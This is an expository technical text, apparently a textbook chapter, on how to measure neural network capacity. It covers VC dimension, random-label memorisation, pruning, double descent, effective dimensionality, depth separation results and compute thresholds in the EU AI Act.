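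The ideal comparison would train each architecture with its own best recipe. Nobody can search all recipes, so a published accuracy is a lower bound on what an architecture can do. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.1% with its first weights to 80.4% with later ones, although the set of functions it can represent did not change. A gap between two architectures may therefore reflect a difference in the functions they can represent, or only that someone put more effort into tuning one of them.

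The training recipe can affect accuracy as much as a large difference in size. PyTorch's first and second sets of weights for RegNetY were trained with different recipes. RegNetY-1.6GF with the second set and RegNetY-32GF with the first both reach 80.9% accuracy, although the larger network has 13 times the parameters and needs 20 times the arithmetic.

### Pre-training data

The images a network trains on before ImageNet also affect its accuracy without changing the counts. PyTorch's four sets of weights for RegNetY-16GF all have 83.6 million parameters.

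| Weights | Multiply-adds (billions) | Top-1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First weights, ImageNet only | 15.91 | 80.4 |
| Second weights, ImageNet only | 15.91 | 82.9 |
| SWAG, final layer trained on ImageNet | 15.91 | 84.0 |
| SWAG, all layers trained further on ImageNet | 46.73 | 86.0 |

The SWAG weights come from a network first trained to predict the hashtags of billions of public Instagram images. In the third row, all layers but the last keep their weights from hashtag training, and the network is 1.1 points more accurate than the best version trained only on ImageNet. The network in the fourth row uses larger images, so that row is not a comparison at equal FLOPs.

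Extra training data can also determine whether a larger network is more accurate. The vision transformer ViT-L/16 has 304 million parameters and ViT-B/16 has 87 million. Trained only on ImageNet, ViT-L/16 has an accuracy of 79.7% and ViT-B/16 has 81.1%. With SWAG pre-training and only the final layer trained on ImageNet, ViT-L/16 has 85.1% and ViT-B/16 has 81.9%. All four results use the same image size.

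### Training compute as a threshold in law

Regulators also use an operation count as a rough sign of capability, but they count the whole training run, not one forward pass. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOPs. Developers of such models have additional duties, including risk assessment. The threshold is more than three million times the roughly $2.8 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs needed to train ResNet-50 for 90 passes through its training data.

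The 600-pass recipe A1 needs nearly seven times the training compute of a 90-pass recipe, although the finished network takes the same compute to run. But two recipes with the same training compute can give different results, as A2 and T2 did for ResNet-50.

Sara Hooker (2024) argues more broadly in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold is likely to miss some risky models. The Act partly addresses this by allowing the European Commission to designate models below the threshold and to change the threshold as the technology develops.

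## Parameter count and the functions a network can fit

New training recipes raised ResNet-50's accuracy by more than four points without changing the functions it can represent, so accuracy is only indirect evidence of what a network can represent. Parameter count seems more direct, because each extra parameter gives training another number to adjust, so a network with more parameters should be able to compute more functions.

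A larger network can compute everything a smaller one can if its architecture contains the smaller one. A 5 × 5 kernel with zeros around its edge acts as a 3 × 3 kernel. A layer with 128 channels can imitate one with 64 if the next layer gives the extra channels zero weight. An extra residual block whose weights are all zero passes its input on unchanged. The larger network may not compute anything more, though. For example, a second linear layer with no nonlinearity before it adds parameters but no new functions.

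AlexNet and ResNet-152 both have about 60 million parameters, but each can fit functions that the other cannot. Comparing their representational power requires measuring these sets of functions directly.

### VC dimension

A set of yes-or-no classifiers shatters $m$ points if, for each of the $2^m$ ways to label the points 0 or 1, some classifier in the set produces that labelling. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points that the classifiers shatter, and it is infinite if there is no largest. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) gives this standard definition.

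Classifiers that split the plane with a straight line have VC dimension 3. The class notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) show that a line can produce all eight labellings of three points that form a triangle. No line can label the corners of a square so that one diagonal pair gets 1 and the other gets 0, and no other arrangement of four points can be shattered either. Three points in a row cannot be shattered, because no line separates the middle one from the other two, but the definition requires only that *some* set of three points can be.

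A linear classifier in the plane has three parameters, two weights and a bias, and its VC dimension is also three. In $d$ dimensions both numbers are $d + 1$. Axis-aligned rectangles in $d$ dimensions have $2d$ parameters, and their VC dimension is also $2d$ (University of Washington, 2026, course exercise).

A finite VC dimension limits how many ways a set of classifiers can label a given set of points. Ten points in the plane have 1024 possible two-class labellings, and by the Sauer–Shelah lemma, lines can produce at most $1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176$ of them. As the number of points grows, the number of labellings that the classifiers can produce grows at most polynomially, while the total number doubles with each point.

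For networks with ReLUs, Bartlett and colleagues bracket the largest VC dimension $d(W, L)$ that a network with $W$ parameters and $L$ layers can have:

$$c \cdot WL\log(W/L) \;\le\; d(W,L) \;\le\; C \cdot WL \log W,$$

where $c$ and $C$ are constants. At a fixed depth, doubling the parameters therefore slightly more than doubles the maximum capacity. This is the best theoretical support for parameter count as a measure of power, though depth matters just as much in the formula.

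The lower bound applies to a network built specifically to reach it. Bartlett and colleagues store the desired labels in the binary digits of the weights, and later layers extract them. With $n$ stored weights of $m$ digits each, roughly $m + n$ parameters can shatter $m \times n$ points. An ordinary network with the same counts may have a much lower VC dimension.

The activation function also matters. If the units use a step function instead of a ReLU, the maximum VC dimension is proportional to $W \log W$ at any depth. With no activation function, the network is a linear classifier, and its VC dimension is at most one more than the number of inputs, however many parameters it has.

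So does the position of the parameters. The detailed upper bound replaces $L$ with an average depth,

$$\bar L = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=1}^{L} W_i,$$

where $W_i$ is the number of parameters in layers 1 to $i$. Suppose a three-layer network has 900, 50 and 50 parameters in successive layers. Then $\bar L = (900 + 950 + 1000)/1000 = 2.85$. With 50, 50 and 900 parameters, $\bar L = (50 + 100 + 1000)/1000 = 1.15$. The two networks have the same parameter count and depth, but the bound for the one with its weights near the input is about two and a half times as large.

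VC dimension was meant to guarantee generalisation. If a network has many more training examples than its VC dimension, its error on new data must be close to its training error. For ResNet-50, $WL$ is about 25.6 million × 50 = 1.28 billion, a thousand times the number of ImageNet training images, so the guarantee puts no useful limit on the network's error on new images.

### One parameter that fits any labels

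The classifiers that output the sign of $\sin(\omega x)$ have a single parameter $\omega$ and infinite VC dimension, so the link between VC dimension and parameter count suggested by lines and rectangles does not hold in general. LORIA's *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension*, a teaching page from a French computer-science laboratory, shows how to choose $\omega$ to fit any labelling of the points $x_i = 2\pi \cdot 10^{-i}$ with + and −. The formula is $\omega = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sum_i 10^i\right)$, where the sum covers only the points labelled −.

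For three points labelled −, + and −, $\omega = (1 + 10 + 1000)/2 = 505.5$. At the three points, $\omega x$ is 50.55, 5.055 and 0.5055 full turns. A sine is negative in the second half of each turn, so the signs are −, + and −, matching the labels. Fitting more points only requires a larger $\omega$.

Sine functions have infinite VC dimension, but they can fit arbitrary labels only on well-chosen points. *Structure of universal formulas* (2023) points out that a sine cannot produce the signs + + + − + on five evenly spaced points. If the angle increases by $v$ from each point to the next, the values on either side of any point add up to $2\cos v$ times the value at that point. The first three values are positive, so $\cos v$ must be positive. But the third and fifth values are positive and the fourth is negative, so $\cos v$ must also be negative, which is a contradiction.

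Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, removes even this restriction for lists of numbers at $x = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$ The function

$$f_\alpha(x) = \sin^2\!\left(2^{x\tau}\arcsin\sqrt{\alpha}\right)$$

reproduces any such list to $\tau$ binary digits with a suitable $\alpha$. Boué uses it to draw animals, play a voice saying "Hello world" and generate small colour pictures.

A simpler version of the trick stores 0.5 and 0.75 in one number, using two binary digits for each. In binary they are 0.10 and 0.11, and joining their digits gives $\alpha = 0.1011$, which is 0.6875 in decimal. The first two digits of $\alpha$ give the first number. Multiplying $\alpha$ by 4 shifts the digits two places and gives 2.75, and dropping the whole part leaves 0.75, the second number. The sine formula performs the same shift smoothly.

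The digits of $\alpha$ encode all the information. A list of 1000 numbers at 8 bits each needs 8000 bits, or about 2400 decimal digits, far beyond the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic. The function also captures no pattern in the list, and Boué shows that it fails to predict how a time series continues.

Bits are harder to cheat with than parameters. Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, uses a standard theorem that bounds error on new data by training error plus

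$$\sqrt{\frac{|d(h)| + \log(2/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $|d(h)|$ is the number of bits that describe the trained model, $m$ is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with probability $1 - \delta$. The simplest description lists every weight. For the small Inception network with 1,649,402 parameters, at 32 bits each, that makes 52.8 million bits. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the extra term is about 23. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound says nothing. It would only start to say something below about 3100 weights.

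### Fitting random labels

Better constants could not have made such a bound useful for the small Inception network, because its gap between training and test error can be as large as chance-level guessing allows. Zhang and colleagues trained it and three other networks on random CIFAR-10 labels, with the optimiser settings unchanged and without weight decay or data augmentation.

| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels (%) | Test accuracy, true labels (%) |
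|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.8 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.8 | 76.1 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.4 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.3 | 50.5 |

All four networks memorised nearly all 50,000 random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with true labels. The networks also fitted the training data when Zhang and colleagues replaced the images with random noise. On ImageNet, the larger Inception V3 fitted 95.2% of 1.28 million random labels from 1000 categories, but its test accuracy was 0.11%, which is about chance.

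The same paper proves that a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and only $2n + d$ weights can memorise any outputs for any $n$ distinct inputs of $d$ numbers each. The proof uses $d$ weights to turn each input into a single number, different for each input, and sorts the inputs by that number. It then gives each input its own ReLU, which switches on just before that input.

Suppose three inputs become 1, 2 and 3, the ReLUs switch on at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the desired outputs are 1, 0 and 1. Only the first unit is on at input 1, with value 0.5, so its output weight must be 2. At input 2 the first unit contributes 3, so the second unit, with value 0.5, needs weight −6. At input 3 the first two units contribute 5 − 9 = −4, so the third unit, with value 0.5, needs weight 10. Each new input adds one equation and one unknown weight, so a solution always exists.

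Zhang and colleagues cropped the CIFAR-10 images to 28 × 28 × 3 = 2352 numbers, so the theorem's construction needs 102,352 weights. The small Inception network has sixteen times as many, but a convolutional network cannot arrange its weights as the proof requires. The evidence for what Inception can fit therefore has to come from the experiment. Shattering the training images would mean fitting *every* labelling, and there are too many to try. But if the network could fit only a small share of them, it would very probably have failed on a randomly drawn one.

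The experiment rules out the explanation that these networks do well on new images because their architecture can only produce simple functions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if the set of functions were simple, training and test error would have to stay close together. Random labels force test error to be high, so training error would have to be high too, but it is nearly zero.

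That does not rule out explanations based on the function that training selects, or on the data. Training on real images may produce functions quite unlike the ones that memorise noise. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that pre-training VGG-16 on random labels sometimes helped it to learn true labels for other images and sometimes hindered it.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that regularisation helps networks generalise but is not the fundamental reason they do. Weight decay stopped the small AlexNet from fitting random labels, but Inception V3 fitted 91% of its random labels with dropout and weight decay switched on. When trained on ImageNet's true labels, Inception V3 reached 59.8% test accuracy without regularisation and 77.8% with all the regularisers on.

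### Dense layers against convolutions

The fully connected network with three hidden layers memorises random labels as well as the small Inception does, but scores 33 points lower on true test images. A fully connected, or dense, layer can compute every function that a convolution of the same input and output size can, as well as others that the convolution cannot.

A 3 × 3 kernel applied to a 4 × 4 image can produce a 2 × 2 output. A dense layer from the same 16 inputs to the same 4 outputs has 64 weights. Setting 28 of them to zero, so that each output depends only on its own 3 × 3 patch, leaves a locally connected layer with 36 weights. Making all four outputs share the same nine weights gives the convolution. Each restriction reduces the set of functions the layer can compute, so the dense layer can reproduce the convolution exactly, but most dense layers have no equivalent convolution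 of this form.

Neyshabur measured how the restrictions affect accuracy on images. The deep network has eight convolutional and two fully connected layers, and the shallow one has one convolutional and two fully connected layers. Neyshabur built locally connected and dense versions of both, choosing widths that gave the dense versions about 256 million parameters. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

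| Network | Parameters (millions) | After 400 passes (%) | After 4000 passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, convolutional | 1.45 | 88.8 | 89.8 |
| Deep, locally connected | 3.42 | 86.1 | 86.1 |
| Deep, dense | 256 | 64.8 | 63.6 |
| Shallow, convolutional | 138 | 84.1 | 87.1 |
| Shallow, locally connected | 147 | 81.5 | 85.9 |
| Shallow, dense | 256 | 72.8 | 78.6 |

The deep dense network can compute every function that the convolutional one can and has 177 times as many parameters, but it is 24 points less accurate. Most of the loss comes from giving up locality. The deep network's accuracy falls by 2.7 points when its convolutional layers are replaced with locally connected ones, and by another 21 when those are replaced with dense ones.

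Parameter count does not determine performance even among dense networks. Neyshabur also trained a dense network whose hidden layers have equal width, with the same depth and 256 million parameters as the shallow dense network in the table. It reached 69.2% after 400 passes, 3.6 points lower.

Some setting of a dense network's weights gives the convolutional solution, but training misses it. d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019) tested why in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*. They took a small convolutional network with three layers of 64 channels, which reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. At various points during its training, they copied it into a dense network that initially computed exactly the same function, then continued training with all the dense weights free to change.

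An ordinary dense network of that shape reached between 55% and 57.5% accuracy. Starting from an *untrained* convolutional network's weights raised this to 62.5%, with the same number of parameters and the same set of functions. When d'Ascoli and colleagues converted the convolutional network to a dense one after about 20 passes over the data, the dense network became more accurate than the convolutional network it came from. So the dense network's extra functions can be useful, but only if training starts from a good region.

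The dense networks also stayed close to their convolutional origin. Weights outside the original patches never made up more than 8% of the total weight norm, compared with about 97% in an ordinary dense network. These weights learned rough silhouettes of objects and were useless on their own, but they helped when combined with the convolutional part.

Other researchers have tried to get dense networks to learn convolution without building it in. Neyshabur's β-LASSO, a training method that pushes weights aggressively to zero, brought dense networks to 85.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the shallow locally connected network, and the remaining weights were mostly in local patches. *Weight-Sharing Regularization* (2023) adds a penalty that draws weights towards common values. It reports convolution-like patterns in a dense network's filters and better test accuracy than β-LASSO in its own experiments.

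### Pruning and lottery tickets

β-LASSO removes weights during training. Pruning usually removes them afterwards, and it can remove a great many. Han, Pool and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, trained a network, deleted the connections with small weights and trained the rest further. AlexNet went from 61 million parameters to 6.7 million, and VGG-16 from 138 million to 10.3 million, with no loss of accuracy on ImageNet.

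Those two networks keep most of their weights in huge fully connected layers. Compact networks have fewer redundant weights. Zhu and Gupta (2017) report in *To prune, or not to prune* that the first MobileNet's accuracy fell from 70.6% to 69.5% with half its weights removed, to 67.7% with three quarters removed, and to 61.8% with 90% removed.

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) tested whether a network could be trained without the deleted weights from the start. They trained a network, removed the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their values before training, and trained the resulting sparse network. On small image datasets, sparse networks with at most 10–20% of the original weights matched the full network's accuracy. When Frankle and Carbin gave the same sparse networks new random starting values, the networks learned more slowly and reached lower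 accuracy.

The small network therefore depends on a particular combination of connections and starting values, which the experimenters found by training the large network first. A network with more weights contains more combinations that training could use, which is why the name refers to a lottery. For larger networks, researchers had to reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training rather than their starting values, so some of the learning had already happened in the full network.

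*Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018) found that when pruning removes whole channels, training the resulting smaller architecture from scratch usually works at least as well as keeping the trained weights. The useful result of this pruning is a better set of layer widths, which a designer could have used from the beginning.

Pruning also makes the parameter count misleading. Storing the pruned VGG-16 requires a record of which 10.3 million of its 138.4 million connections survive, which takes at least 53 million bits on top of the 330 million bits for the weights at 32 bits each. A dense network with 10.3 million weights needs no such record, but its weights cannot be placed wherever they turn out to be useful.

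### Double descent

Classical statistics predicts that test error follows a U-shaped curve as the parameter count grows. A model with too few parameters misses real patterns, and one with too many also fits the noise. Large neural networks don't follow this curve. Their test error often falls, rises to a peak near the point where the model can just fit all its training data, and then falls again as more parameters are added, a pattern called double descent.

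Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that in several well-known examples the second fall in test error comes from a change in what the extra parameters do. Their clearest case uses decision trees on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. A tree's parameter count is its number of leaves, and a tree cannot have more leaves than training examples. To add parameters beyond that limit, the original experiment averaged more and more full-sized trees. The test error peaked exactly where the experiment switched from growing one tree to adding trees.

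Curth and colleagues varied the size and number of trees separately. With a fixed number of trees, test error followed an ordinary U or L shape as the trees grew. With trees of a fixed size, test error only fell as they averaged more trees. They could move or remove the peak in test error by switching earlier from growing the trees to adding more of them. A similar experiment with boosting, where each new tree corrects the errors of the previous ones, gave the same pattern.

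Linear regression has one parameter per input feature. When there are more features than training examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and the usual choice is the smallest. Suppose the only training example has features (3, 4) and target 10. Any weights $(a, b)$ with $3a + 4b = 10$ fit it, and the smallest are (1.2, 1.6), which point in the same direction as the example. The model has two parameters, but the example determines the weights only along that direction, and the smallest weights predict zero for any input at right angles to it, such as (4, −3).

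In general, with $n$ examples the smallest solution uses only $n$ directions, however many features there are. Extra features change which $n$ directions are available, and Curth and colleagues show that this alone can reduce the error. They alternated between adding fitted directions and adding spare features, and produced error curves with several peaks, some where features far outnumbered examples.

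Their experiments cover trees, boosting and linear regression, so they do not by themselves explain the double descent of deep networks.

### Counting effective parameters

Curth and colleagues propose counting parameters by how strongly predictions depend on individual training labels. All the methods they study predict with a weighted sum of the training labels, $\hat y(x) = \sum_i s_i(x)\, y_i$. For a set of inputs $\mathcal{I}_0$, the effective number of parameters is

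$$p = \frac{n}{|\mathcal{I}_0|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{I}_0}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(x)^2 .$$

With $n = 100$ examples, a model that always predicts the average label gives each example a weight of 0.01. The squared weights add up to 0.01, so the effective parameter count is $p = 100 \times 0.01 = 1$. A full-grown tree that copies the label of a single training example has $p = 100$. If the model averages two such trees that copy different examples, the weights are 0.5 and 0.5, the squares add up to 0.5, and $p$ falls to 50, even though the raw parameter count has doubled. The double descent curves in their experiments become ordinary U shapes when plotted against $p$.

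Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, use a measure that applies directly to neural networks. It starts from the curvature of the training loss around the trained weights. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \ldots$ are the curvatures along the loss surface's principal directions and $z$ is a positive constant, the effective dimensionality is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + z}.$$

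A steep direction, which the data determine well, adds nearly one to the sum, while a flat direction, along which the weights could move without much effect, adds nearly zero. With four parameters, curvatures of 100, 10, 0.1 and 0.01, and $z = 1$, the sum is 0.990 + 0.909 + 0.091 + 0.010 = 2.0, so the data determine about two of the four parameters.

Maddox and colleagues trained ResNet-18s of different widths on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. Among the networks wide enough to fit the training data, wider ones had more parameters but lower effective dimensionality and lower test loss. *Effective dimension of machine learning models* (2021) similarly estimates how many parameters are active, using Fisher information, a measure of how much a model's predictions change when a parameter changes.

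Curvature is an imperfect measure of functions because it depends on how the weights are scaled. In the two-parameter model $f(x) = abx$ with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab - 1)^2$, the settings $a = b = 1$ and $a = 10$, $b = 0.1$ compute the same function. But the only nonzero curvature is 2 at the first setting and 100.01 at the second, so with $z = 1$ the effective dimensionality rises from 0.67 to 0.99.

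The local learning coefficient avoids this problem. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, $V(\varepsilon)$ shrinks roughly like $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, up to a logarithmic factor, and $\lambda$ is the coefficient. In an ordinary model with $d$ parameters that the data fully determine, $\lambda = d/2$, so $2\lambda$ works as a parameter count.

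With the loss $a^2 + b^2$, the parameter settings with loss at most $\varepsilon$ form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$ and $2\lambda = 2$, as expected for two parameters. With the loss $(ab)^2$, they form a cross along the two axes. Within the square from −1 to 1, the cross has area $4\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1/\varepsilon))$, so $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and $2\lambda = 1$, and the model behaves as if it had one parameter. Counting curved directions at the centre of the cross would give zero, because the loss surface has no curvature there.

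Nobody can compute these volumes exactly for a large network. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) estimate the coefficient by randomly varying the weights near their trained values and measuring how much the loss rises. They checked the estimates on linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the correct value is known from theory, and also applied the method to ResNets and language models. Changing the optimiser's settings changed the coefficient of a trained ResNet, although its parameter count was fixed. In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that the coefficient changed in distinct stages as small transformers trained.

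Nonlinear networks of practical size have no known true value to check the estimate against, and the estimate depends on the settings of the random walk. Comparisons between similar networks are therefore more reliable than individual estimates. All of these measures also need a trained network and its data, so they cannot replace the parameter count, which can be calculated from the architecture alone.

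### A small network that beat MobileNetV2

Cooper, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Architectural Complexity of Neural Networks*, describe a network by the structure of its operations, including how many arrays of numbers a single operation multiplies together. A convolution multiplies two, the input and the weights. By their analysis, self-attention in transformers multiplies three. They then generated 3,028 networks at random, most of which contain an operation that multiplies four.

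Each network consists of the first stage of ResNet-34 or of Swin-T, a vision transformer, followed by one random block of two to five operations. Cooper and colleagues trained them for 50 passes on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 64-pixel images. They used the AdamW optimiser, a learning rate that rises and then falls, and random crops and flips of the images.

A network with ResNet-34's first stage reached 65.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 198,342 parameters, about 8% as many as MobileNetV2, which has 2.5 million and reached 64.3% under the same training settings. After 120 epochs, the gap shrank from 1.2 points to 0.6, with the smaller network at 66.3% and MobileNetV2 at 65.7%. The standard deviations over three runs were 0.15 and 0.32 points, respectively.

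Several details weaken the comparison. The small network was one of 502 random samples of its kind on CIFAR-100, and picking a strong one out of hundreds favours lucky results. All the networks were trained with the same settings, which were not tuned for MobileNetV2. Most of the small network's parameters, about 152,000, belong to ResNet-34's first stage. After 120 passes, that stage alone was 4.1 points less accurate than the small network, which put it within 3.5 points of MobileNetV2 without any new kind of operation.

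Cooper and colleagues say the small network has five layers and MobileNetV2 has 30, but they count whole blocks. By the usual rule, MobileNetV2 has 53 layers, and the first stage of ResNet-34 alone contains at least six convolutions.

The new block has only 46,342 parameters, partly because two of its weight arrays each appear in two operations but are counted once. Its last operation multiplies two sets of features by each other as well as by weights. A single standard convolution cannot compute these products of features, however many parameters it has, because it only multiplies features by fixed weights.

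## What added depth can represent in theory

A single convolution cannot multiply two features together, but two layers with ReLUs between them can approximate the product to any desired accuracy. Since $xy = \tfrac12\left((x+y)^2 - x^2 - y^2\right)$, it is enough to approximate squares, and a sum of ReLUs can approximate $x^2$ with short straight pieces. Ten equal pieces between 0 and 1 stay within 0.0025 of the curve, and a hundred stay within 0.000025.

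### The universal approximation theorem

For any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance, some network with one hidden layer, meaning one layer of ReLUs between input and output, stays within that tolerance of the function over the whole region. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, credit this universal approximation theorem to several proofs from 1989 onwards.

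The universal approximation theorem puts no limit on the width of the hidden layer, and Eldan and Shamir note that the width can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. A simple construction divides each input's range into ten steps and fits the function separately in each resulting cell. That makes 10 cells for one input, 100 for two and $10^{784}$ for a 28 × 28 greyscale image. Cleverer constructions may need far fewer units, but the theorem does not give the number needed for any particular function.

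With unlimited width, one hidden layer can approximate any function that ten can. Depth therefore matters for approximation only when network size is limited, as it is in every real architecture.

### The sawtooth

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, gives the simplest example of a function that is cheap for a deep network and expensive for a shallow one. It starts from a tent-shaped function of one number between 0 and 1:

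$$T(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12).$$

Up to $x = \tfrac12$, only the first unit is on, and $T$ rises from 0 to 1 with slope 2. After that, the second unit subtracts a slope of 4, so $T$ falls back to 0 with slope −2. The two units therefore produce two straight pieces.

Applying $T$ to its own output produces two tents. As $x$ goes from 0 to ½, $T(x)$ rises from 0 to 1, so $T(T(x))$ traces one complete tent. As $x$ goes from ½ to 1, $T(x)$ falls back to 0, so $T(T(x))$ traces another. Each further application doubles the number of tents. After $k$ applications the graph is a sawtooth with $2^k$ linear pieces, whose slopes are $2^k$ and $-2^k$.

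Each application of $T$ folds the interval in half. The inputs 0.3 and 0.7 both give $T(x) = 0.6$, so every later layer has the same output for both, and any pattern the later layers produce appears on both sides of the fold.

Ten applications give 1,024 pieces from 20 hidden units. A network with one hidden layer needs at least 1,023 units to produce the same graph, because the graph has 1,023 bends and each unit adds at most one. The four networks below all compute the ten-fold sawtooth exactly between 0 and 1. Depth includes the output layer.

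| Hidden layers | Depth | Hidden units | Parameters | Multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 layers of 2 units | 11 | 20 | 61 | 40 |
| 5 layers of 4 units | 6 | 20 | 93 | 72 |
| 2 layers of 32 units | 3 | 64 | 1,153 | 1,088 |
| 1 layer of 1,024 units | 2 | 1,024 | 3,073 | 2,048 |

A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units has 3,001 parameters, 49 times as many as the deepest network in the table, but no setting of them lets it compute this function. The number of parameters needed to make up for removed layers varies. Going from ten hidden layers to five adds no units and only 32 parameters, while going from five to two adds more than a thousand.

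### Why composition multiplies pieces and width adds them

If $f$ has $p$ straight pieces and $g$ has $q$, the sum $f + g$ has fewer than $p + q$ pieces, because it can bend only where $f$ or $g$ bends. The composition $f(g(x))$ can have as many as $p \times q$ pieces, because each of $g$'s pieces can cover all the inputs where $f$ bends and so be split into $p$ pieces.

Widening a layer adds terms to a sum, while adding a layer composes one more function. By Telgarsky's bound, a network with one input and $l$ layers of at most $m$ ReLUs computes a function with at most $(2m)^l$ linear pieces. This bound grows polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.

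Telgarsky also gives a lower bound on a shallow network's error in approximating the sawtooth. The sawtooth correctly labels 1,024 evenly spaced points whose labels alternate between 0 and 1. A network with one hidden layer of 64 units has at most 65 pieces, so by Telgarsky's bound it mislabels at least 24% of the points.

Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, extends the argument to comparison networks with more layers. For every whole number $k$, there is a ReLU network with $2k^3 + 8$ layers and $3k^3 + 12$ units whose output differs from that of any network with at most $k$ layers and $2^k$ units by at least 1/64 on average over inputs between 0 and 1. For $k = 20$, the deep network has 16,008 layers and 24,012 units, and the shallow ones have up to 20 layers and up to about a million units. The result also covers shallow convolutional networks with ReLUs and max-pooling,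 with somewhat smaller limits on the number of units. A newer version of the theorem in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) needs on the order of $k^2$ layers in the deep network, which would still be hundreds for $k = 20$.

The sawtooth also depends on steep slopes. After ten folds, moving the input by less than 0.001 takes the output from 0 to 1. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) shows that depth loses its advantage on these functions if one measures a network's complexity by the size of its weights instead of its number of units. Small weights can prevent folding because the output of a tent scaled down to a height below ½ never reaches the falling side of the next tent, so the next layer acts as a straight line and adds no bends.

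### Two layers against three

Telgarsky's deep networks have far more layers than the shallow ones. Eldan and Shamir proved that a single extra layer can matter just as much when there are many inputs. For every large enough number of inputs $d$, they construct a function that a network with three layers of weights can compute with a width proportional to $d^{4.75}$. They also construct a distribution of inputs on which every network with two layers of weights and a width up to $c\,e^{cd}$ approximates the function with a mean squared error of at least $c$, where $c$ is a fixed positive constant.

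Some nearly radial functions, which depend almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin, are much easier to approximate with two hidden layers than with one. With two, the first layer can approximate the square of each input coordinate, and the second can apply a one-dimensional function to their sum. With one, each unit's output varies in only one direction, so approximating ripples that spread in every direction takes units pointing in exponentially many directions in the input dimension.

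The proof allows the two-layer network any weights and covers almost all common activation functions. It applies to fully connected networks and to a distribution of inputs that Eldan and Shamir chose to make the problem hard. They do not specify $c$, so the theorem does not give a minimum width for, say, 784 inputs.

### Counting linear regions

A ReLU network with several inputs divides its input space into regions and computes a different linear function on each. Many authors measure a network's flexibility by the largest number of these linear regions it can have.

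For a network with $n_0$ inputs and one hidden layer of $n$ units, the maximum is $\sum_{j=0}^{n_0}\binom{n}{j}$. With two inputs and 40 units, that is 1 + 40 + 780 = 821. For deep networks with $L$ hidden layers of $n$ units each, where $n$ is at least $n_0$, Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the maximum is at least

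$$\left\lfloor \frac{n}{n_0} \right\rfloor^{n_0(L-1)} R(n),$$

where $R(n)$ is the maximum for a single hidden layer, given by the sum above. Take the same two inputs and split the 40 units into four layers of ten. Each of the first three layers can assign five units to each input and fold it five times, which stacks 25 squares on top of one another. Three layers stack 25³ = 15,625 squares, and the last layer cuts the common square into 56 regions. The total is 875,000.

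The four-layer network has more parameters, 371 compared with 161. A network with one hidden layer and at most 371 parameters can have up to 92 units, which give at most 4,279 regions.

These multiplications depend on the layers being much wider than the input. If every layer is as wide as the input, the first factor in the formula is 1 and the formula shows no benefit from depth. As Eldan and Shamir point out, a large region count also does not by itself put a lower limit on a shallow network's error, so it is not a separation theorem.

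### Almost every function of one kind of convolutional network

The results so far show that *some* functions need depth. In *On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning*, Cohen, Sharir and Shashua (2015) proved that almost all functions do, in networks they call convolutional arithmetic circuits. These networks have local connections and pooling, and may share weights across positions, but they have no ReLUs between layers and pool by multiplying values instead of taking the largest.

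Both networks take an image as $N$ patches and compute $M$ features of each in a first layer. The deep network then applies 1 × 1 convolutions and merges patches in pairs, so it has $\log_2 N$ hidden layers. The shallow network merges all the patches in a single step. If the deep network's first hidden layer has $r$ channels, then for almost every setting of its weights, the shallow network needs at least $\min(r, M)^{N/2}$ channels to approximate the same function arbitrarily well. "Almost every" means that randomly drawn weights have zero probability of being an exception.

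With 64 patches, ten features per patch, ten channels in every layer and ten output classes, the deep network has six hidden layers and, without weight sharing, 12,700 parameters. The shallow one needs $10^{32}$ channels.

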